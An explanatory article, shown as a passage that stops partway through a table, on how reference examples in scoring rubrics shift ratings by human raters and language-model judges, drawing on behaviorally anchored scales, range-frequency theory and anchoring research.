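# How reference examples in grading rubrics shift scores from human and model judges

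## What is an anchored rubric, and what can an example do to a score?

A rubric is a written guide for scoring one kind of work, such as school essays, job interviews or a chatbot's answers. For each score it has a level description, which says in general terms what that score requires ("a 4 is accurate but leaves out a minor step"). Many rubrics also include reference examples, which are concrete pieces of work or behavior that represent a level of quality, so that the judge can compare new work with them. Any description or example that belongs to a point on the scale is an anchor, and a rubric with anchors is an anchored rubric. Examples are less predictable than descriptions because a description contains little beyond the standard it states, while a sample essay also has a length, a tone, a topic and particular mistakes, and a judge may respond to any of these.

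Psychologists who study numerical estimates use "anchor" differently, to mean a number that pulls a person's estimate toward it. For example, a house's asking price can pull a buyer's estimate of its value. This kind of anchor comes without a sample of work.

For most of the history of rubrics the judge was a person. Now it is often a model judge, a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models or of people. AI developers use model judges to compare systems and to supply feedback during training, where human grading would be too slow. The model gets its instructions in a grading prompt. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide such a prompt into a task description, the item to grade, a rubric, and an optional reference answer with its score. Here is a short invented prompt with those parts:

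| Part | Text that the judge receives |
| --- | --- |
| Task description | Grade a pupil's answer to a science question. Write one sentence of feedback, then give a whole-number score from 1 to 5. |
| Rubric (five level descriptions) | 5: right cause, clearly explained. 4: right cause, with a small gap. 3: a relevant fact, but the cause is missing. 2: a relevant fact, but a wrong cause. 1: nothing relevant. |
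| Reference example, with its score | "The Moon goes around the Earth, so it looks different during the month." Score: 3 |
| Item to grade: the question | Why does the Moon have phases? |
| Item to grade: the answer | "The Sun always lights half of the Moon. As the Moon circles us, we see more or less of the lit half." |

The example in this prompt is a scored reference answer, because it responds to the same question as the pupil's answer and comes with a score. The prompt still works without that row, since the level descriptions define the scale. This makes it easy to isolate the example's effect by grading the same answers with and without the row and comparing the scores. Li and colleagues at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group came across such an effect by accident while using a model judge on a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point response,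 the scores of other, unrelated responses changed.

### Where example-based scales came from

Scales made only of numbers or adjectives leave each rater to fill in the meaning. *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity* (Finley, 1975) describes a test in which the psychologist Edwin Ghiselli had people rank fourteen adjectives for job success from best to worst. They ranked "satisfactory" anywhere from fifth to eleventh. Two supervisors who both tick "satisfactory" may therefore mean quite different levels of performance.

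One early remedy was to use people as the examples. A company picked several "key men" whom every rater knew and used their average ratings as fixed points for aligning the rankings of everyone else. Finley cites a 1933 study by Uhrbrock and Richardson for this method. The method depends on all the raters knowing the same few people equally well, which is hard to achieve in a large organization.

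Examples of behavior are easier to reuse in new settings than examples of people. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) describes the standard method for collecting them, which grew out of the psychologist John C. Flanagan's work during the Second World War in the US Army Air Forces' Aviation Psychology Program, which selected and classified aircrew. A critical incident is an observable piece of behavior, complete enough that an observer can draw conclusions about the person, in a situation where the purpose and consequences are fairly clear. "Critical" means that the behavior mattered to the outcome, for better or worse, and the incident need not be an emergency. For example, "Did not tell the night shift that the machine had lost its safety guard, so they ran it for three hours" is a critical incident, but "poor communicator" is not, because it doesn't describe a specific behavior.

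In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall used incidents to mark the points on a scale. They wanted different raters to read these anchors in the same way, so they borrowed a check from translators, who test a translation by having someone else translate it back. In their version, called retranslation, a second group sorts the incidents again, and an incident is kept only if the group agrees on where it belongs. The method spread quickly. Sprecher (1965), in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, applied it to engineers, and *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974) applied it to hospital nurses under the name "Behavioral Expectation Scale". These scales are now usually called behaviorally anchored rating scales, or BARS. A later relative, the mixed standard scale, shuffles the examples and hides their levels from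 the rater.

### How to build a behaviorally anchored scale

*The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors* (Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues, 1994) describes a US Army project that used this procedure. First, in seven workshops, 93 supervisors wrote descriptions of 841 incidents. The workshop leaders taught them to record what a supervisor had done, the background and the consequences.

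Three psychologists then sorted the incidents into dimensions, the separate aspects of performance that each get their own scale. Working alone, each devised a set of categories from a first batch of roughly 350 incidents. They compared the results, agreed on a common set, and revised it after trying it on a second batch and again after a third. The final set had twelve dimensions, including "Resolving Employee Conflicts" and "Showing Integrity and Honesty".

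For the retranslation, the team cut the pool to 600 incidents, mostly by removing those that were illegible, fragmentary, nearly identical to others or about several things at once. A new group of 66 supervisors then read the definitions of the twelve dimensions and assigned each incident to a dimension. They also rated how effective the behavior was, from 1 (extremely ineffective) to 9 (extremely effective). Because 600 incidents were too many for one person to judge in a four-hour workshop, the team divided them into packets, and at least 16 people judged each incident.

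The team then applied two rules to decide which incidents to keep. First, at least half of the judges had to sort an incident into the same dimension, and 421 of the 600 incidents met this rule. (Before the final count, the team dropped two judges whose sorting matched the majority only 53% and 56% of the time, against an average of 84%.) Second, the judges' ratings of the incident's level had to be close together, with a standard deviation of no more than 1.333 points. With 16 judges, that limit keeps the standard error of an incident's average rating to at most 1.333 / √16, or a third of a point. After both rules, 325 incidents remained.

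The two rules catch different problems. Of the 29 safety incidents that passed the sorting rule, 26 also passed the rule on spread. Of the 19 conflict-resolution incidents that passed the sorting rule, only 9 did. Judges could agree that an incident was about handling a conflict and still disagree about how well the supervisor had handled it. Such an incident would make a bad anchor because raters would disagree about which level it showed.

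Of the 325 incidents that survived, about 57% showed high performance and about 40% showed low performance. Fewer than 3%, or fewer than ten incidents, had average ratings in the middle third of the scale. The workshops had asked mainly for examples of good and poor supervision, and ordinary conduct is hard to remember as an incident. Sadacca and colleagues wrote most of the middle descriptions themselves, as statements halfway between the high and low ones. The middle anchors of a scale can therefore be its weakest, even after all this checking.

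Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, call such scales time-consuming and expensive to construct. They tried to cut the cost by gathering incidents for job-interview scales online from 68 respondents. Examples for model judges can be much cheaper. Li and colleagues had one language model write reference answers to fit the descriptions of levels 1 to 4 and a second model check the fit, repeating the process until each answer passed. This resembles retranslation with one judge instead of sixteen, so it doesn't measure how much a wider group would disagree about an answer's level.

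### Four changes that an example can cause

Suppose a judge grades five answers from 1 to 10, first with no example in the rubric and then with one, and the pass mark is 7. The scores below are invented so that each column isolates one kind of change as far as possible.

| Answer | No example | Level shift | Scale compression | Change in rank order | Crossing the pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
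| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| E | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

A level shift is a change in the average score with no change in the work. Here every answer loses a point, as might happen if the example made the judge stricter. Scale compression means the judge uses a narrower part of the scale than the differences in quality warrant. The average stays at 6, but the gap between A and E shrinks from eight points to four. In the rank-order column, A overtakes B, and D overtakes E. In the last column, only C's score changes, rising one point from a fail to a pass.

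How much each of these changes matters depends on how the scores are used. A developer who compares two AI systems with one fixed prompt can tolerate a level shift if it affects both systems equally. The same shift is serious if the developer changed the example between last year's test and this year's, because it will look like progress or decline. Someone choosing the best of several answers needs only the order to be right. With a pass mark, a change of any size affects the result only if it moves an answer across the mark. Real data usually show several of these changes at once, and compression will often move answers across a pass mark that lies away from the center.

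### How to measure the changes

Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found that studies of rating quality often gave the same name to different statistics, so two papers on "halo" (the spread of a general impression into ratings of separate traits) might have measured different things. Most of the evidence on examples comes from five measures.

The mean difference is the average score with the example minus the average score without it. It is in points of the scale, so a difference of 0.5 is large on a five-point scale and small on a hundred-point one. Cohen's d removes the units by dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the scores:

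d = (mean with example − mean without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is normally pooled, meaning averaged over the two conditions. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The value of d depends on the sample as well as the judge. The same one-point shift gives a much larger d when the answers are all about equally good than when they range from terrible to excellent. Some studies instead divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which can give a very different number from the same data.

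The flip rate is the share of items whose score changes when only the grading prompt changes. Mean absolute deviation is the average size of those changes, ignoring their direction. Li and colleagues define both against a baseline prompt with no reference answer. For n items, where s is an item's baseline score and s′ its score under the altered prompt:

flip rate = (number of items with s′ ≠ s) / n

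mean absolute deviation = (sum of |s′ − s|) / n

A judge may also give different scores on two runs of the same prompt, and the example does not cause those flips. Li and colleagues limited them by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. With human raters, or with a model at a higher temperature, a fair test compares the flip rate attributed to the example with the flip rate between two runs of an unchanged prompt.

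Rank correlation measures how well two sets of scores agree on order. The common version is Spearman's ρ (rho), which is 1 when the orders are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

If A and B swap places, and D and E do too, four answers each move by one rank. The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Pearson's r, which is often reported with ρ, uses the scores rather than their ranks and measures how close they come to a straight-line relation.

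Applied to the invented scores, the measures give this:

| Measure | Level shift | Scale compression | Change in rank order | Crossing the pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Cohen's d | −0.32 | 0 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Flip rate | 100% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Rank correlation with the original scores | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
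| Standard deviation (3.16 without example) | 3.16 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 3.19 |
| Answers that pass (2 without example) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Every measure misses something. The mean difference is zero for both compression and reordering, because the gains and losses cancel. The flip rate is highest for the level shift, which changes neither the order of the answers nor which ones pass, and lowest for the one change that reverses a decision. Rank correlation changes only with reordering. The distinction Tinsley and Weiss draw between reliability and agreement in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* explains why. Judges who put the same answers in the same order are reliable relative to one another, but they agree only if they also give the same scores. A study that reports only correlations could therefore miss the effect of an example that lowered every score by one point.

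### Why a changed score is not yet an error

These comparisons are all between the judge's new scores and its old ones, which may have been wrong. Suppose a panel of experts had given the five answers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Then the judge was originally a point too generous, and the example in the level-shift column corrected it completely. The flip rate is 100%, and every flip is an improvement. Something close to this can happen in practice. When Li and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer with full marks, many scores changed, but agreement with human scores generally improved.

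Research on human raters ran into the same problem. Patterns that look like rating errors, such as leniency (too many high scores) or central tendency (bunching around the middle), may be accurate, yet psychologists judged rating scales by them for decades. Finley points out that a work unit may have only highly proficient people left because the weak ones have already gone, in which case a supervisor who rates them all highly would be right. Checking the accuracy of ratings requires some measure of the work itself. *The Interactive Effects of Format and Training on Performance Appraisal Accuracy*, a 1984 dissertation by Pulakos, compared ratings with "true scores" for scripted performances on videotape. Pulakos also reviewed earlier studies that had measured both the supposed errors and actual accuracy, and the correlations between the two ranged from only .00 to .26. A lower average or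 a wider spread is therefore weak evidence that a set of scores is better.

A claim that an example has distorted or improved the scores needs an outside standard: scripted work of known quality, scores from a panel of experts, or ordinary human ratings if nothing better exists. The standard has to be independent of the example being tested, and it is easy to choose one that isn't. Li and colleagues had no human scores for two of their four sets of test questions, so they used scores from another model, GPT-4.1, as the standard. They report that GPT-4.1 had itself graded with a full-mark reference answer in its prompt, so a judge given the same kind of answer could agree with GPT-4.1 partly because similar answers had influenced both. On the two sets that had human scores, GPT-4.1's rank correlation with them was only 0.60 and 0.64. Human scores are a better test of a reference answer, as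 long as the human graders had not used the same answer.

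## Why would an example change how a rater uses a scale?

An example in a rubric could change a score in two ways. It could change what the judge notices in the work, so that the same answer seems better or worse. Or it could leave the judge's impression of the work unchanged but change the number the judge thinks it deserves. Rescaling the scores afterwards can correct for a change in how the judge uses the numbers, but not for a misreading of the work. Psychologists have studied versions of this question since at least the 1950s, mostly with materials much simpler than essays, such as weights, squares and the heights of famous buildings.

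### Toward a near anchor, away from a distant one

An example can pull scores toward its own level, which psychologists call assimilation, or push them away from it, which they call contrast. Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958), in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, produced both effects with the same apparatus. Six male students pulled a handle to lift six hidden weights, ranging from 55 to 141 grams, and rated each from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). In the first session, each student made 300 judgments with no reference weight. In each of nine later sessions, they made 300 more, but before each one they lifted an anchor weight that they were told to treat as a "6". The anchor stayed the same within a session but varied across sessions, from 141 grams, equal to the heaviest weight in the series, to 347 grams.

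Without an anchor, the students used the six categories about equally often. With the 141-gram anchor, their ratings moved up, toward the anchor. With anchors far above the series, the ratings moved down and clustered in the lower part of the scale. All six students showed this pattern with minor variation. Two smaller experiments, with four and three people, placed the anchor at the light end instead. In one of them, the series began at 75 grams. Ratings moved toward anchors of 75 and 71 grams and away from much lighter ones, though the shift away was weaker than with the heavy anchors.

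Much of the contrast follows from the instructions. If 347 grams is a 6, 55 grams is still a 1, and the steps between are equal, then each step is about 58 grams. The 141-gram weight, which used to be a 6, now belongs at about 2.5. A student who moved it down was using the scale as the experimenter had redefined it. A rubric redefines the scale in the same way when its example of a top score is far better than anything the judge will see.

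The assimilation is harder to defend. The 141-gram weight already belonged in category 6, so calling it a 6 gave the students no new information. There were six weights for six categories, so a general upward shift meant the students put more weights in the wrong category. A 125-gram weight may simply feel the same as a 141-gram one lifted just before it.

Sherif and colleagues also expected an anchor's effect to depend on its distance relative to the spread of the series. They reasoned that weights from 400 to 800 grams would have a wider zone of assimilation than weights from 500 to 700 grams, although both series center on 600. If the same is true of written work, an example slightly better than the best answer could raise scores in a varied batch and lower them in a batch of similar answers.

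### Range-frequency theory

Allen Parducci, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a more exact account of how the surrounding items affect a rating. Range-frequency theory treats a rating as a compromise between two habits. One is to divide the range from the worst item to the best into equal steps. The other is to use every category equally often. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes the compromise as:

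J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position in the range, and F is its position in the ranking. For an item of quality s among N items, ranked from the lowest up, they are:

R = (s − min) / (max − min)

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

The weight w sets how much the range counts compared with the ranking. Parducci uses 0.5 in his worked predictions, which weights the two equally. Multiplying J by 4 and adding 1 converts it to a score from 1 to 5.

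Take an answer of quality 60, in arbitrary units, and put it in two different sets:

| Items the judge has in mind | R | F | J | Score of the answer at 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 60, 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| 0, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The answer loses 1.2 points because the answers around it are better. The best and worst answers are the same in both sets, so the whole loss comes from the answer's lower rank.

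Reference examples affect the score if the judge counts them among the items, which the theory does not guarantee. If the judge does, the effect of adding one example to the first set depends on the example's quality. An example of quality 40 raises the answer's score from 3.8 to 3.9 because it adds an item below the answer. An example of quality 80 lowers the score to 3.5 because it adds an item above the answer. An example of quality 150 lowers it to 3.1 because it also extends the range.

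A very good example also squeezes the other scores together. Go back to the first set, and replace the top item of 100 with one of 150. The two answers below it, at 30 and 60, change like this:

| Quality of the top item | Score of the answer at 30 | Score of the answer at 60 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

The gap shrinks by only a fifth of a point, but a judge limited to whole numbers would score these answers 3 and 4 before the change and both 3 after it. The gap can shrink only so far, because a better top item reduces the differences in R but doesn't change the ranks. With six items and w at 0.5, adjacent answers in the ranking always stay at least 0.4 points apart. With more items, this minimum is smaller.

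The theory has predicted ratings well when the materials are simple. In one of Parducci's experiments, people turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction with each win from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range, while the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents a turn. The formula predicted average ratings of 4.5 and 3.5, and the actual averages were 4.5 and 3.4. Parducci also calculates that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent ones would lower its predicted average rating from 4.5 to 4.0, because the better prize makes all the others look worse.

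Parducci also lists ten comparisons from published experiments on squares, dots, sweetened drinks, numbers, money and facial expressions. In every one, an item near the middle of the range got a lower rating when most of the other items were high than when most were low. The difference ranged from 11% to 42% of the length of the scale, or roughly 0.4 to 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Parducci used the data sets he had available, many of them his own, and nearly all concern simple sensations, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect on graded essays.

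The formula cannot produce assimilation toward an example above the answer, because an extra item at or beyond the top of the range can only lower the scores of the answers beneath it or leave them unchanged. Sherif and colleagues' result with the 141-gram anchor therefore needs another explanation. The formula also cannot reverse the order of two answers, since both R and F are higher for the better one. It can shift scores, compress them, create ties and move an answer across a pass mark, but if an example makes the worse of two answers score higher, some other effect is responsible.

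### Does the context change the impression, or only the number?

Range-frequency theory describes the ratings, but different processes could produce the same ratings. In *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) used a task close to grading to try to find out where the change occurs. They asked 160 undergraduates to rate the overall performance of invented students from "Very Very Bad" (1) to "Very Very Good" (9), based on one or two exam scores. Forty invented students appeared in both versions of the two-exam class, and the other 120 made the class mostly weak in one version and mostly strong in the other. As the theory predicts, the forty got higher ratings in the weak class.

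The judges might have compared each exam score with the rest of the class, changed their impression of it, and then combined the two impressions. Or they might have formed the same overall impression in both classes and changed only the number they gave it. To tell which, Mellers and Birnbaum looked at how much a good second exam helped a student, depending on the first exam. It helped most after a low first score in the weak class and after a high first score in the strong class. If context had changed only the impressions of individual scores, the pattern should have been the same in both classes. The reversal suggests that judges spread out their ratings in whichever part of the scale held most of the class. Once the researchers allowed for this, their estimates of how judges valued each exam score were almost identical in the two classes.

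This is good evidence that context can change how judges use the numbers without changing their impression of the work. It also fits the prediction that context doesn't change the order of the items. But the work being judged in this experiment was only a pair of numbers, and there are few ways to see an exam score of 25 differently. An essay has strengths and weaknesses that a judge may or may not notice, so an example could affect the judge's impression of it in more ways.

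### Why short scales may be more exposed

The number of categories changes how strongly context affects ratings, at least in people. In *The Category Effect with Rating Scales*, Parducci and Wedell (1986) had people rate the same squares among others that were mostly small or mostly large. The effect of context was more than twice as large with three categories as with nine.

Their explanation is that raters have a third habit, giving identical items the same rating, which makes it harder to use all the categories equally often. Suppose, for example, that a rater sees five sizes of square in 18 presentations. From smallest to largest, the sizes appear 6, 5, 3, 2 and 2 times. With three categories, equal use means about six squares in each. The rater can come close by putting the smallest size in category 1, the next size in category 2, and the other three sizes in category 3. If the frequencies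 are reversed, so that large squares are more common, equal use puts the three smallest sizes in category 1, and the middle size moves from the top category to the bottom one.

With nine categories, a rater who used them equally would put two squares in each. That would mean spreading six identical squares over three categories, which people are reluctant to do. Instead, they space the sizes evenly along the range, and changing the frequencies doesn't affect that spacing.

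Most rubrics have between three and six levels, so this result is a reason to expect them to be sensitive to the choice of examples. However, Parducci and Wedell's squares came without level descriptions, and a rubric that says a 2 requires "a relevant fact, but a wrong cause" leaves the judge less freedom to use the categories equally. A longer scale may also help much less with exam answers than it did with squares. If the explanation is right, a nine-point scale helped because the same few squares kept coming back. Answers to an exam question are nearly all different, so a judge can still spread them equally over nine categories.

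### Scale distortion and selective accessibility

Neither range nor rank explains why a judgment would move toward an example. The main theories of assimilation come from research on numerical estimates, in which people see a number rather than a sample of work. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (Harris and Speekenbrink, 2016) describes the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than a number from a wheel of fortune, and then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates.

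Under scale distortion theory, which Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012, seeing a number changes what other numbers seem to mean but not the person's idea of the object. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2019) illustrates this with a giraffe. A weight of 1,000 pounds may seem reasonable for a giraffe, but it seems enormous to someone who has just considered 15 pounds, so they choose a smaller number for the same animal. Contrast on the scale therefore produces assimilation in the answer, meaning that the estimate moves toward 15.

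Under the theory of selective accessibility, which Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997, a comparison changes a person's idea of the object being judged. Someone asked whether a giraffe is heavier or lighter than 15 pounds first considers whether it could weigh 15 pounds, which brings to mind whatever is light about a giraffe, such as its thin legs. Those features are still easy to recall when the person estimates its weight, so the giraffe itself seems lighter. Similarly, a judge who compares an essay with a clumsy example might start by looking for clumsy sentences and find some.

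If a number shifts later estimates by distorting the scale of pounds, a number in tons should not affect an estimate in pounds. Consistent with this, Frederick and Mochon found that people who had estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds gave higher estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but people who had estimated the whale's weight in tons did not.

Harris and Speekenbrink repeated the test with an elephant. They also asked some of their 835 participants to say whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant before estimating the giraffe's weight.

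| What people did first | Mean estimate of the giraffe's weight (pounds) | Cohen's d against no elephant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,131 | n/a |
| Estimated the elephant in pounds | 1,488 | 0.34 |
| Estimated the elephant in tons | 1,065 | −0.03 |
| Estimated the elephant in pounds, then compared the animals | 1,593 | 0.45 |
| Estimated the elephant in tons, then compared the animals | 1,588 | 0.39 |

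The first three rows replicate Frederick and Mochon's results. The last row is a problem for their theory of scale distortion, because the effect carries over from tons to pounds once people have compared the two animals. People may have converted the tons into pounds, which would make the result consistent with the theory. The result also depends on excluding five people who put the giraffe at under 10 pounds and had probably answered in tons.

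To rule out conversion, Harris and Speekenbrink also changed the dimension. People estimated a wolf's weight, said whether a giraffe weighs more, and then estimated the giraffe's height. Their average estimate was 16.5 feet, against 19.8 feet for people who had not thought about a wolf. It is hard to see how a weight in pounds could distort a scale of feet, but a giraffe that seems lighter could easily seem shorter too. A follow-up with random numbers gave less clear results, because a low weight again reduced the height estimates but a high weight did not raise them.

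Another experiment, the one closest to a rubric, favors scale distortion. Mochon and Frederick (2013) asked people whether a camera costs more or less than $6, $900, a pack of batteries or a washing machine. The batteries and the washing machine cost about $6 and $900 in shops. People's average estimate for the camera was $164 after the $6 comparison and $376 after the $900 one. It was $158 after the batteries and $189 after the washing machine, a difference that could be due to chance. Selective accessibility predicts an effect for both prices and objects, since comparing a camera with a washing machine should bring expensive cameras to mind. Harris and Speekenbrink suggest, tentatively, that people are unsure what washing machines cost, so the comparison may have changed their idea of the washing machine more than their idea of the camera. A reference example without a score is like the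 washing machine, and adding a score is like stating the washing machine's price.

If a number distorts the scale, the next number on that scale should distort it again and replace the earlier effect. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this with 512 people in Prague. They first compared each of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and a football field, with a random number of meters from spinning wheels, then estimated the objects' sizes in the same order. Twelve other questions about meters therefore separated each number from its estimate, yet each number still affected the estimate for its own object. Estimates differed by about 234 meters between the lowest and highest possible numbers (95% confidence interval 173 to 294). The estimate a person had made immediately before had a much smaller effect, which was not reliable across objects.

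This is the strongest evidence here against scale distortion as a general explanation. The result could still fit scale distortion if people remembered each random number and thought of it again when they came to the estimate, or if they treated the height of a tower and the length of a bridge as separate scales. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, also used several versions of the task and replicated the effect of one estimate on the next, which scale distortion explains best.

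### What replications did to selective accessibility

Selective accessibility fits Bahník's result easily, since features that a comparison brings to mind could stay there for a while, but the theory has a poor record in replications. Mussweiler and Strack reported some of its main support in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with a test from the literature that they regarded as a signature of the theory, and a fifth with a different method. None of the five produced evidence for the theory. Bahník tested it more directly in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* by asking people to name an example from a category after they had compared it with a number.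 The comparison did not bring to mind examples that matched the number.

There is some contrary evidence. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that comparing a quantity with a number should have no extra effect on a person's estimate if the comparison brings to mind only what they would have thought of anyway. They found that the effect did disappear in such a case.

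There is now little reason to assume that selective accessibility is at work whenever a judgment moves toward an example. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) go further in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* and call selective accessibility falsified. That seems too strong, because Harris and colleagues themselves concluded that some of the earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis, and failing a shaky test is weaker evidence against a theory than failing a good one.

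An older idea, from Tversky and Kahneman, is that people start from the number shown, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. Lewis and colleagues add that people stop because they dislike extreme answers when they are unsure, and a large adjustment feels extreme. Röseler and colleagues tested whether people with less time stay closer to the number, as they should if they adjust step by step. Four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total found no such effect. In the first, people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints that were twice or half the true length. Estimates averaged about 1,570 kilometers longer after the high hints than after the low ones, and a two-minute limit did not make this difference significantly larger. People with the limit answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried, so this study was a weaker test of the idea than intended.

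### What the theories predict for a scored example

All these theories predate their use on rubrics, and a scored example combines three things that the experiments kept separate: a sample of work, a number, and an instruction that the work deserves that number. Two small changes to a rubric would separate them. One replaces the example labeled "3" with a better piece of work, and the other keeps the work but changes its label from 3 to 4. The table applies each explanation to the next answer the judge scores.

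| Explanation | Better work, same label of 3 | Same work, label raised from 3 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge follows the label | Score falls, because a 3 now requires more | Score rises, because a 4 now requires less |
| Range-frequency theory | Score falls or stays the same | No change, because the formula ignores labels |
| Scale distortion | No change, because the number is the same | Score rises toward the new number |
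| Selective accessibility | Score rises, as the judge looks for similar strengths | Score rises if the judge asks whether the answer is also a 4, and otherwise stays the same |

Changing the label is easier to test, but it does a poor job of separating the explanations, because a judge who sensibly follows the rubric and a judge whose sense of the numbers has been distorted would both give higher scores. Changing the work is more informative because the explanations predict score changes in different directions. But a falling score could still mean either contrast or that the judge is just following the rubric. It is also hard to say what selective accessibility predicts when the example is extreme, since its proponents have also used it to explain contrast.

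The order of the scores can also help distinguish these explanations. Range-frequency theory, scale distortion and following the label all change the number that goes with an impression, so better answers should still score at least as high as worse ones. Selective accessibility can change the order. An example full of vivid metaphors might lead a judge to notice the metaphors in one essay and raise its score, while the score of a better-argued essay without metaphors stays the same.

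## How do the choice and placement of examples change human ratings?

### Examples that match what the rater saw

Murphy and Constans (1987), in *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, tested whether a true but untypical example can distort a rating. They had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate them on scales with behavioral anchors. The scales included examples of things the lecturer really did on the tape but that misrepresented the overall performance. Some raters saw good examples and others saw bad ones. Raters scored a lecturer higher when the scale mentioned a rare good moment than when it mentioned a rare bad one.

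Half the raters read the scales before watching the lecture, and half read them afterward. If the examples had directed people's attention during the lecture, they should have had more effect on those who read them first. The effect did not differ reliably between the two orders, so Murphy and Constans concluded that the examples may bias what people recall but probably do not bias what they observe. This conclusion is less secure than the main result because it depends on the absence of a difference. If the raters formed four groups of 45, the effect would have had to differ between the two orders by about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

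Explanations other than biased recall also fit. Suppose a scale has "loses the thread of the argument" next to a 2, and the rater saw the lecturer do that once. The rater may remember the rest of the lecture well and still give a 2, because the scale seems to require it. Reading order would make no difference here either. Which explanation is right matters for written work, because a grader can reread an essay to correct a faulty memory, but if the grader is following the scale, rereading will only confirm that the essay matches the example.

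Murphy and Pardaffy (1989), in *Bias in Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, ran two more studies in which they changed the anchors on just one of these scales and compared ratings of other aspects of the performance, which varied in how similar they were to the first. The bias did not spread to those ratings in either study, and they concluded that it would not have a substantial effect on performance ratings in organizations. That is reasonable if the final score is an average over many scales. If a misleading example lowers one of five ratings by a point, the average falls by only 0.2. But a rubric with a single score has no other ratings to average with the biased one, and a rubric that takes all its examples from weak moments could lower every rating.

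Piotrowski, Barnes-Farrell and Esrig (1989), in *Behaviorally Anchored Bias*, repeated and extended the original experiment. Cambon and Steiner (2015), in *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating Processes*, cite all three papers as suggesting that a scale's format can influence both what raters observe and what they recall. Murphy and Constans's comparison of reading orders supports only the claim about recall.

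### Examples from a different pool of work

In school writing tests, the reference examples are usually anchor papers, which are pupils' essays that represent the score points in the rubric. In an experiment reported in *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), raters scored the same writing samples with the same rubric but two different sets of anchor papers. One set came from the pupils' own grade and the other from across three grade levels. The scores and the rank order of the samples differed between the two sets.

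Different groups of raters used the two sets, so one group could simply have been stricter. The researchers used Rasch models to estimate each essay's quality separately from each rater's severity, and they attributed the difference to the anchor papers. General strictness also would not explain the change in order. It is harder to rule out that the two groups valued different things in an essay.

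The choice between these sets depends partly on what the score should mean. With anchor papers from one grade, a top score means excellent work for that grade, so a pupil who improves exactly as fast as the rest of the class would get the same score every year. With anchor papers from several grades, that pupil's score could rise from year to year. A school that wants to measure progress needs anchor papers from several grades and needs to use the same ones every year.

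Matthews (2000), in *Anchor paper selection procedures and their impact on direct writing assessment*, examined Tennessee's state writing test from 1993 to 1998. The anchor papers did not represent the whole student population, and the regions that had supplied the most anchor papers also had higher average scores. Raters may have given higher scores to essays that resembled the anchor papers, or regions with better writers may have supplied more of them. The Tennessee data cannot separate these two explanations. Matthews, who consulted for the program and was the main writer of its technical manual, concluded that the school systems' averages might not be accurate.

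### How a mixed standard scale works

The level of an example matters as well as its content. The clearest experiment on this used the mixed standard scale, which Blanz and Ghiselli introduced in 1972 to reduce leniency and halo. For each aspect of performance, the scale has three examples, or "standards": one high, one middle and one low. The rater sees the examples for all aspects in random order, without their levels, and says whether the person is better than, equal to or worse than each one. Someone else then converts the three answers for each aspect into a rating from 1 to 7:

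| Compared with the high example | Compared with the middle example | Compared with the low example | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | Better | Better | 7 |
| Equal | Better | Better | 6 |
| Worse | Better | Better | 5 |
| Worse | Equal | Better | 4 |
| Worse | Worse | Better | 3 |
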